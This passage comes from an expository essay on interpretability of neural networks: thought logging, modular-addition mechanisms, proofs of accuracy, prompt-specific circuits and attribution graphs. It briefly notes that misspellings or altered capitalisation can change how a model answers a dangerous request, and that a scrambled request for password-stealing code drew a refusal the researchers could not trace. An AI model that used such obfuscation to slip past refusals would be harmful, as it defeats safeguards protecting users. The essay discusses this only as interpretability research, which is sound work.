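Chalmers proposes a programme that would address single runs by identifying a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or supposing that something is true, or wanting it to be true. Finding the system's concepts isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters a great deal whether the thought is a goal or only a supposition.

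Philosophers distinguish dispositional attitudes, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular moment. Chalmers expects a network's dispositional attitudes to be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. On this view, the lasting belief about kangaroos and the passing thought about them can be different states, which removes part of the difficulty that Ramsey and colleagues raised.

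His central aim is thought logging, which means automatically recording a system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, held with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. It then records the goal of making that move and the move itself. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log could be infinite. He therefore suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most important ones.

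Chalmers would like to add two kinds of record. Reason logging would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming it. Mechanism logging would identify the internal parts responsible for each attitude. A thought log might show that Clouseau was thinking about both the hotel and the train when he concluded that the butler was lying, but only a reason log would show which thought led to the conclusion.

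Nobody can yet produce such logs in general. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations to detect a particular proposition, such as that a black piece is on a certain square of a board. But they must choose the proposition in advance, and they need separate tests to find out whether the network uses what the probe detects. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes that detect names and countries separately and then match them to form propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers points out that probes like these find belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it can misrepresent what produced the answer.

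He also considers the objection that researchers don't need attitudes because they already have the algorithm. He accepts that the algorithm will often give better predictions, but thinks it would be hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations and would not show why the system acted. The last point is doubtful because someone with the algorithm and the activations could work out exactly which changes would have altered the move. The point about generalisations is stronger. Many different arrays of activations might amount to judging that the queen move wins, and a description in terms of judgements can group them together.

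### Two logs for one system

Suppose a chess program gives each possible move a score and plays the move with the highest one. Every move it plays fits two interpretations. In the first, the program wants to win, and the score is its estimate of the chance of winning. In the second, it wants to lose, and the score is its badly mistaken estimate of the chance of losing.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* draws on Quine and Donald Davidson to raise a problem of this kind for thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of a system, there may be no unique log to recover, and the result will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The paper applies this to interpretations that consider a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. It concludes that researchers must either find stricter constraints or give up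 the idea that the best interpretation fixes a system's attitudes.

Chalmers can appeal to two constraints, information (what a state is correlated with) and use (what the state goes on to cause). The chess program's score is high in positions from which it usually wins, so the score carries information about winning. That counts heavily against interpreting the program as wanting to lose. But Chalmers acknowledges that information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave a state's content unsettled.

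This objection is less serious if the competing logs differ only in their labels. Swapping "odd" and "even" in the XOR machine, for example, doesn't change the links between states. The objection is more serious when two interpretations group the activations differently. The artificial neuron that halves its value at each step was both a memory for the last bit and a counter with three levels, so it would have two accurate logs with different entries. I would give up on a unique log in such cases, but some logs would still be wrong, such as one that interpreted values in the upper half of the neuron's range as meaning that the first bit was a 1.

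### Treating neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, present their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They run a network on many sample inputs and list one neuron's activation for each input. They call this list the neuron's reasons vector, and use it to calculate how strongly the neuron favours a proposition such as "the image shows a 3". Each input gets a weight of e raised to the power of the neuron's activation, which changes the odds that the proposition is true:

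strength = ½ ln(new odds / old odds)

Suppose two of four equally likely images show a 3, so the old odds are 1 to 1. If the neuron's activation is 2 for both 3s and 0 for the other images, each 3 gets a weight of e², or about 7.4, and each other image gets a weight of 1. The new odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the strength is ½ ln 7.4, or about 1. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the proposition. One neuron can count towards several propositions to different degrees, so the method doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning.

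Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and reversed and enlarged their activations. This changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. Making the network give a particular wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. When they trained a network to have stronger reasons for its answers, the success rate rose to between 60 and 80 per cent for all ten. That network also resisted deliberately misleading noise better, classifying 78.6 per cent of images correctly at one noise level, compared with 69.9 per cent for a network with ordinary training.

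They also used the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten activations in the last layer turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones in 97.9 per cent of cases, and the opposite change worked in 98.6 per cent. These activations can clearly control the answer. But they come just before the output, and the researchers changed them by very large amounts, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer.

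A reasons vector is also a type-level description, despite its name. It summarises how a neuron responds across 1,024 inputs, so it is the same whether or not the neuron contributed to a particular answer. Explaining that answer would require following the activations in that run and working out how each neuron affected the next. Hornischer and Leitgeb suggest connecting the vectors into a network of reasons, but leave this for future work.

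### Rules that describe the problem

A rule can sometimes explain a network's answers without describing how the network produces them. Griffiths and colleagues propose using this idea to settle the dispute that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level of explanation, which states the problem a system solves and what a good solution looks like, and the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps the system uses.

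Griffiths and colleagues think that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic remain useful at the computational level. Networks learn from text, computer code and mathematics that people produce, and these largely follow symbolic rules. A network that imitates them well will therefore behave roughly as the rules require, whatever its internal steps. For example, the rule about mammals and fish correctly describes the answers Network A learned to give, whether or not anything inside the network sorts the animals into groups.

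They argue that behaviour which once seemed to require symbolic steps is therefore no longer good evidence of such steps. Language models routinely combine familiar words in new ways. About 67 per cent of the sentences that the early model GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Modern networks still follow rules imperfectly, as people do. For example, a misspelling or a change of capitalisation can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request.

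Griffiths and colleagues allow that some networks may carry out symbolic procedures internally. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that merely implement traditional symbolic systems and networks that use no symbols at all. Finding out where will require examining the mechanisms that trained networks use.

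## Does a trained network have one general mechanism for each task?

One reply is that nobody needs to look for mechanisms, because a trained network's weights already explain everything it does. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend a version of this reply in *What is Interpretability?*. They argue that four standard accounts of scientific explanation all apply to a network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density.

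### Are the weights already an explanation?

The network has 18 layers and puts each image in one of four classes, from fatty to dense. In clinical use it agreed with radiologists 90 per cent of the time. Under Hempel and Oppenheim's model, Erasmus and colleagues would explain one classification by listing all the weights, the arrangement of the layers, the image's pixel values, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. These premises entail the classification, and the weights serve as the laws. A statistical explanation would cite the training procedure and the 41,479 training images to show that accurate answers were likely. A causal explanation in Salmon's style would follow signals from node to node, and a mechanistic one would describe the nodes and layers and what they do.

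They accept that hardly anyone would understand the full list of weights. But a valid deduction remains valid however many premises it has, so they think a complex explanation is still an explanation, even though it is harder to understand. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

The deduction from the weights also passes Woodward's test, because anyone who has the weights can change a pixel and recalculate the output. But it doesn't show whether the network has a general mechanism. The deduction would work just as well for a network that had memorised every answer separately, because that network would have weights too.

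Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, deny that the weights provide any meaningful understanding. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define and train a network that recognises objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Training produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one but can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

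Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that some tasks may not have one. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves out a great deal that matters. Object recognition may also lack a compact description. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No shorter principle entails these facts, so a network that has learned thousands of them has to store them.

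The two papers both separate having the weights from understanding the network, so they disagree less than they seem to. It is still an open question whether any description of the network is both shorter than the weights and just as general. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument assumes what they call explanatory optimism, which is roughly the conjecture that people can understand the mechanisms networks rely on. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about Go, the conjecture will be false for some tasks and true for others.

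### Addition on a circle

The best evidence for a single general mechanism comes from modular addition, a task with a very short rule. The rule is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

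When Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network, they found that it gives each candidate answer c a score that closely follows this formula:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The sum runs over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and αₖ is the weight of each one. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

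Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. The scores for k = 1, for k = 2 and for both together (with each α equal to 1) are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

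For k = 1, we can picture the seven numbers in order around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154 degrees and 6 is at 309 degrees. These angles add up to 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. Each candidate's score depends on how close it is to that position. For k = 2, neighbouring numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart, so 1 and 3 are farther from 2 and score lower.

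The second frequency helps a little here and would help far more with a large p. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer's score would exceed the next-highest score by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015.

The network doesn't store angles as such. Its embedding turns each number into cosines and sines, and later layers combine them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p

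For the example with k = 1, this gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 103 degrees.

The scoring formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. This is close to what Davies required for tacit knowledge of a rule, because one mechanism produces the answers for all the pairs, including thousands not in the training set. We can also trace a single run through this mechanism, from the positions of 3 and 6 on the circle to the position of their sum and then to the scores. The middle state represents the sum, although it consists of graded quantities.

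The same network worked differently earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues measured its performance with only the five frequencies and its performance without them. They found that it first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training procedure penalises large weights. Accuracy rose suddenly in this last phase. For a while, then, the network contained both a general mechanism and memorised answers, and either could have contributed to its answer for a training pair.

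### Clocks and pizzas

A different network might do the same task in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, and reported that a standard transformer used it. They then trained a transformer with constant attention. This network could not use attention to multiply the cosines and sines together, and it learned a different procedure, which they called the "pizza".

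The pizza procedure also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if deciding which slice of a pizza an olive is on. For one frequency, the score is

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

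The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, because the midpoints of distant pairs lie close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, though both sums equal 2. On a clock face the factor can be zero. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so on that circle they don't show whether the sum is 8 or 10.

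Other frequencies compensate because numbers far apart on one circle are often close on another. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.90 when k = 2. Zhong and colleagues saw this when they restricted the constant-attention network to some of its circles. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The standard transformer got every sum right with three. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel or used even more complicated procedures.

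These results suggested that small changes in design could lead to different algorithms for the same task. But in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. A network does something similar but less exact. Each frequency favours a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all these groups. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found this pattern in networks of several designs.

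Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that ordinary training ever produces the clock. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and looked at all the neurons for one frequency together. In both networks the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as the pizza procedure predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result, whether their attention was constant or adjustable. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the inputs to its neurons formed the surface of a doughnut, which becomes the disc when projected onto fewer dimensions.

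Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, that their pizza networks gave scores surprisingly like a clock's, which may explain part of the confusion. Alongside each main frequency, these networks had a weaker one at twice its value, which compensated for the main frequency on pairs from opposite sides of the circle. Clock-like scores are therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock mechanism.

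The argument from the Chinese remainder theorem is less decisive than the disc. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, two networks can share an algorithm without being strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, because their basic operations may differ. The disc is evidence that the networks also share an intermediate step.

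### Testing a general explanation by proof

A formula that fits 95 per cent of the variation could still be wrong about the cases people care about. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes the stricter test of using an explanation to prove that a network reaches some minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. This is in effect the deduction that Erasmus and colleagues recommend, repeated for each input. It gives the exact accuracy without using any understanding of how the network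 works.

Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism in these networks. An attention head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. If the numbers are 20, 31, 50 and 12, nearly all the attention goes to 50.

A proof that only separated the network into its main paths took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. One that relied more heavily on the mechanism took about 2 million and guaranteed 70 per cent. The proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. A vague explanation therefore gives a useless guarantee, and one that repeats the weights gives a very long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

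But a low guarantee doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. Networks contain small, noise-like irregularities that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to short proofs. A proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy also leaves open how the network handles the remaining inputs, even when it answers them correctly.

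Yip and colleagues applied the test to a pizza network. Earlier researchers had described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked its behaviour only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer computes its outputs. Each neuron contributes roughly the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, an area equal to ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The approximation is good because the rectangles are spread fairly evenly along the curve. They could therefore set a useful limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair, in time proportional to the number of weights.

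Researchers had to write these proofs by hand. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), this is the main obstacle to using the proofs on larger models. Researchers have therefore tested general explanations only for small networks built for a single task.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A language model learns arithmetic from text along with everything else, so there is less reason to expect it to use one simple mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models do simple sums with what they call a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. Most of these heuristics are far too weak to produce the answer alone.

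When a model adds 47 and 35, one neuron might make answers in the eighties more likely, another answers that end in 2, and a third even numbers. Many numbers get a boost from at least one of these neurons, but only 82 gets a boost from all three. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs, a method for tracing individual runs, and found a similar division of labour when the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

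This resembles the approximate remainder theorem, where each frequency also favours some candidates and the right answer is the one they agree on. But the frequencies all follow a single formula, while the heuristics may have nothing in common except their subject. The shortest accurate description of a bag of heuristics is a list of its heuristics. Lillicrap and Kording expected trained networks to be like this when the task is complicated, but addition has a very short rule, so a simple task doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a simple mechanism.

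Some evidence suggests that language models also use circles. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that several models represent numbers along a helix, which is a circle stretched into a coil, and add by a version of the clock procedure. The two accounts could both be partly right, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 2 is responding to a position on a circle of ten. But the evidence so far doesn't support the claim that every language model has one complete procedure for addition.

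### One sentence task, several circuits

Another much-studied task is indirect object identification. A model reads "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and should continue with "Justin". Researchers had usually looked for a circuit for this task by averaging over many such prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt.

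They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In half of the prompts the recipient's name comes first, as Justin's does above. In the other half it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which should continue with "Kelly". They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and traced only the prompts that a model answered correctly.

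Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly raise the score of the correct name. If one of these is an attention head, ACC++ then traces why it attended to a particular word. The head scores pairs of words using a table of weights, which ACC++ splits into simple pieces. Each piece matches one direction in the activations of the attending word with one direction in those of the other word. Anything an earlier component has added along such a direction counts as a possible signal.

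ACC++ then estimates how much each signal contributed to the attention, taking into account that all the earlier words compete for it. It calculates the effect of removing the strongest signals one at a time, until the attention falls below a set threshold. It counts the removed signals as causes, then repeats the procedure for the attention heads that sent them, working backwards towards the input. The resulting circuit is a trace of one run, and finding it takes only one pass through the model.

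To measure the distance between two circuits, Franco and colleagues divided the number of links the circuits share by the number that occur in either, and subtracted the result from 1. If there are ten links in total and six are in both circuits, the distance is 0.4. Two links counted as the same only if they also carried the same signal. The groups were much less distinct when the researchers ignored the signals and compared only components or connections.

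They found no single circuit for the task in any of the three models, and the reasons the circuits varied differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, and the order of the names made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended weakly to separate by name order, but many groups mixed both name orders and wordings. Two Gemma circuits for prompts with the same wording were on average hardly more alike than two chosen from the whole set.

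An attention head in GPT-2's layer 9 copies the right name to the output in both groups, but quite different signals direct it to that name. When Kelly's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. Another head adds a matching mark to the final word "to", and this match makes the layer 9 head attend to "Kelly". Justin's name comes first, so that mark would not fit. The head instead finds it through more general signals about repeated structure in the sentence.

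These descriptions need some caution because another language model wrote them after seeing texts in which each signal was strong. The researchers then tested whether each description could distinguish such texts from random ones. The descriptions did so reliably for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The evidence that the circuits differ doesn't depend on the descriptions, but it does depend on the tracing method, and other methods might not find the same circuits.

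Franco and colleagues propose studying one representative circuit for each family of prompts. They choose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family, so it is a trace of an actual run, not an average of many. This seems a sensible compromise for GPT-2 Small, where the families are distinct. It is less useful for Gemma, where the circuit for one prompt may reveal little about the circuit for another with the same wording.

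A later version of the work, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extends the comparison to four languages. The models reused many components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. How similar the circuits were to one another was consistent with how closely the languages are related.

A network that uses several circuits for a task can still have one general mechanism. A computer program may contain the instruction "if the name comes first, do this, otherwise do that", so two runs can execute different lines of the same program. GPT-2's weights are the same for every prompt, so something in them must lead the two kinds of sentence through different circuits. A general explanation of how GPT-2 does the task would have to include what each circuit does and what determines which one is used. The order of the names is a large part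 of what determines this in GPT-2, but nobody has yet found a comparably simple condition for Gemma.

### Regularities instead of circuits

Some researchers would rather look for regularities that appear only when many components act together, as physicists do with the temperature and pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording report that many neuroscientists hope to find a similar middle level of description for the brain, and the same hope applies to artificial networks.

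Modular addition supports this hope more than the separate "clock" and "pizza" accounts of it might suggest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with 512 neurons in the middle layer that add modulo 23. Each neuron responds to one frequency, and its contribution to the scores has a useful part and a misleading part. The misleading parts largely cancel out because the neurons are spread evenly around the circle. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

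They also worked out what is left after the cancelling in a simplified network that uses every frequency equally. The right answer gets the highest score, and smaller false peaks remain at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer is 2. Up to an overall scale set by the weights, the formula gives 2 a score of 2.5, gives 6 and 5 (the remainders of twice 3 and twice 6) 0.75 each, and gives every other number −1.

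The vote still works after some changes to how each neuron responds. He and colleagues trained a network whose neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They then replaced this function with the absolute value or the square, and the network still got every sum right. When they used the input itself or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing. The vote depends on the function treating positive and negative inputs partly alike, which a circuit diagram of the original neurons would not show.

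Such regularities can also describe training. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. He et al. showed in a simplified setting that the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and eventually dominates. This law describes how the weights develop, which Lillicrap and Kording thought researchers should study.

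Those two nevertheless doubt that the comparison with gases extends to complicated abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may still be affected by experiences from long ago. The neurons in a modular addition network are unusually like atoms, since those with the same frequency differ mainly in their position around the circle. The components of a language model are much less alike. Averaging over them might reveal regularities in how GPT-2 handles sentences in general, but it would probably lose the mark that distinguished Kelly from Jack. Losing such detail is rarely a problem with a gas, because people seldom need to know why a particular molecule ended up in the left chamber.

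## Can the path from one input to one output be traced inside a language model?

People often need to know why a language model gave a particular answer, especially if the answer was wrong or dangerous. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for reducing the unreadably long record of a run's activations to a diagram of labelled states, with arrows showing how much each state contributed to later ones. They call the diagram an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one and tests the method mainly on a small 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling to the public.

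### A stand-in with readable parts

Many of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for such a diagram, even though they are the natural choice. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. To avoid this problem, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers.

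The transcoder's units are its features. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer. If the sum is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation, and otherwise the activation is 0. An active feature then adds something to the imitated output of the feed-forward layer at its own level and at every later one. Training reduces two quantities at once:

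loss = (error in imitating the feed-forward layers) + (penalty for active features)

The penalty keeps nearly all the features at 0 most of the time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely, so the labels are interpretations, not part of the network.

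Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a stand-in model that can produce text by itself. The best stand-in for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers made this test harder by using only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. But a stand-in that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct the stand-in separately for every prompt they study.

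### Correcting the stand-in for one prompt

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. Where the transcoder's imitation of a feed-forward layer differs from the layer's actual output, they add the difference as a constant, which they call an error. They also fix the attention scores and the factors that rescale activations at the values the original model computed for this prompt. The corrected stand-in model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

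Fixing these values also makes the arithmetic simple. Between one feature and the next, the only remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants. The input to any feature t is therefore an exact sum:

input to t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here s runs over everything earlier that can affect t, aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection from s to t on this prompt. Each product aₛwₛₜ is one arrow in the graph. The graph starts at the prompt's tokens and the errors, and ends at the candidate next tokens.

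Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from two other features and an error:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error | – | – | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the threshold is 1.5, the "Austin" feature is active at 3.0. Turning off "Texas" would reduce the input to 1.0, below the threshold, and the feature would become inactive. Turning off "say a capital" would leave 1.8, and the feature would stay active but weaker. The sum therefore shows which states were present, how much each contributed, and which ones the result needed. This kind of information was missing when Clouseau held two beliefs, either of which was enough for his conclusion.

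A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

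### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph traces how Haiku produced the answer "Austin" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for Texas active between the input and the output. The features for Dallas helped activate the Texas group. The word "capital" helped activate a separate group that promotes the names of capitals, and the two groups together promoted "Austin".

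The researchers then tested the Texas group by suppressing it and activating features for California. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that the model now answered "Sacramento". The later steps evidently supplied the capital of whichever state they were given. If Haiku had memorised "Austin" as the response to this question, the swap should not have produced the capital of a different state.

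In the graph, the Dallas features connect to the features that promote "Austin" both through Texas and directly, so an association between the two cities also contributed to the answer. VentureBeat took the result to show a real chain of reasoning rather than the repetition of memorised associations, but that describes only the route through Texas. The explanation "it said Austin because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas" is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the direct connection.

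Ameisen and colleagues also gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed features that promote the right initial in the right place, and these fed others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Three separate features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because all that mattered here was that the word begins with D. Reversing the sign of the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

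The researchers ran the same kind of test on Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, which uses separate paths for the rough sum and the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph had correctly separated the two paths, but it wasn't accurate enough to predict the last digit.

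### What an exact match leaves open

The errors added to the corrected stand-in guarantee that it matches the original exactly on its prompt, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Suppose the original multiplies two numbers and the stand-in adds them. On 2 and 3, the original gives 6 and the stand-in gives 5, so the researcher adds an error of 1 to make the outputs agree. The researcher can tell the two apart only by changing the input while keeping the error at 1. If the 2 becomes a 4, the original gives 12 and the stand-in gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

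Ameisen and colleagues made many such changes. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first influenced the second in the graph, and again by how much removing the first affected the second in the original model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, which is good for a method that wasn't designed to predict removals. They also made the same change in the corrected stand-in and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in broadly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the effects differed greatly in size. A short stretch of a graph is therefore more reliable than a prediction that depends on many layers.

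The number of steps in a trace can also depend on the stand-in. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer, because one of its features can contribute to many layers. This makes the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If this also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph omits part of the model's computation.

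Researchers can barely trace some runs. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming arrows, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Researchers can also mislabel features. For addition, they could check each feature against every possible problem, and they found that they had mislabeled some. For example, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

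### Why the information moved

In the acronym graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it worked mainly by affecting where the model's attention went, which the graph takes as given. A connection between features at different positions runs through attention heads. If a head would carry a signal with a strength of 0.8 at full attention, but gave half of its attention to the position the signal comes from, the weight in the graph is 0.4. The graph doesn't explain why the head gave that position half of its attention rather than none.

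This omission can remove the most important part of an explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed little more than an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. A reader could have guessed without the graph that the model copied the name. The graph left out the interesting part, which is how the model found the right word to copy.

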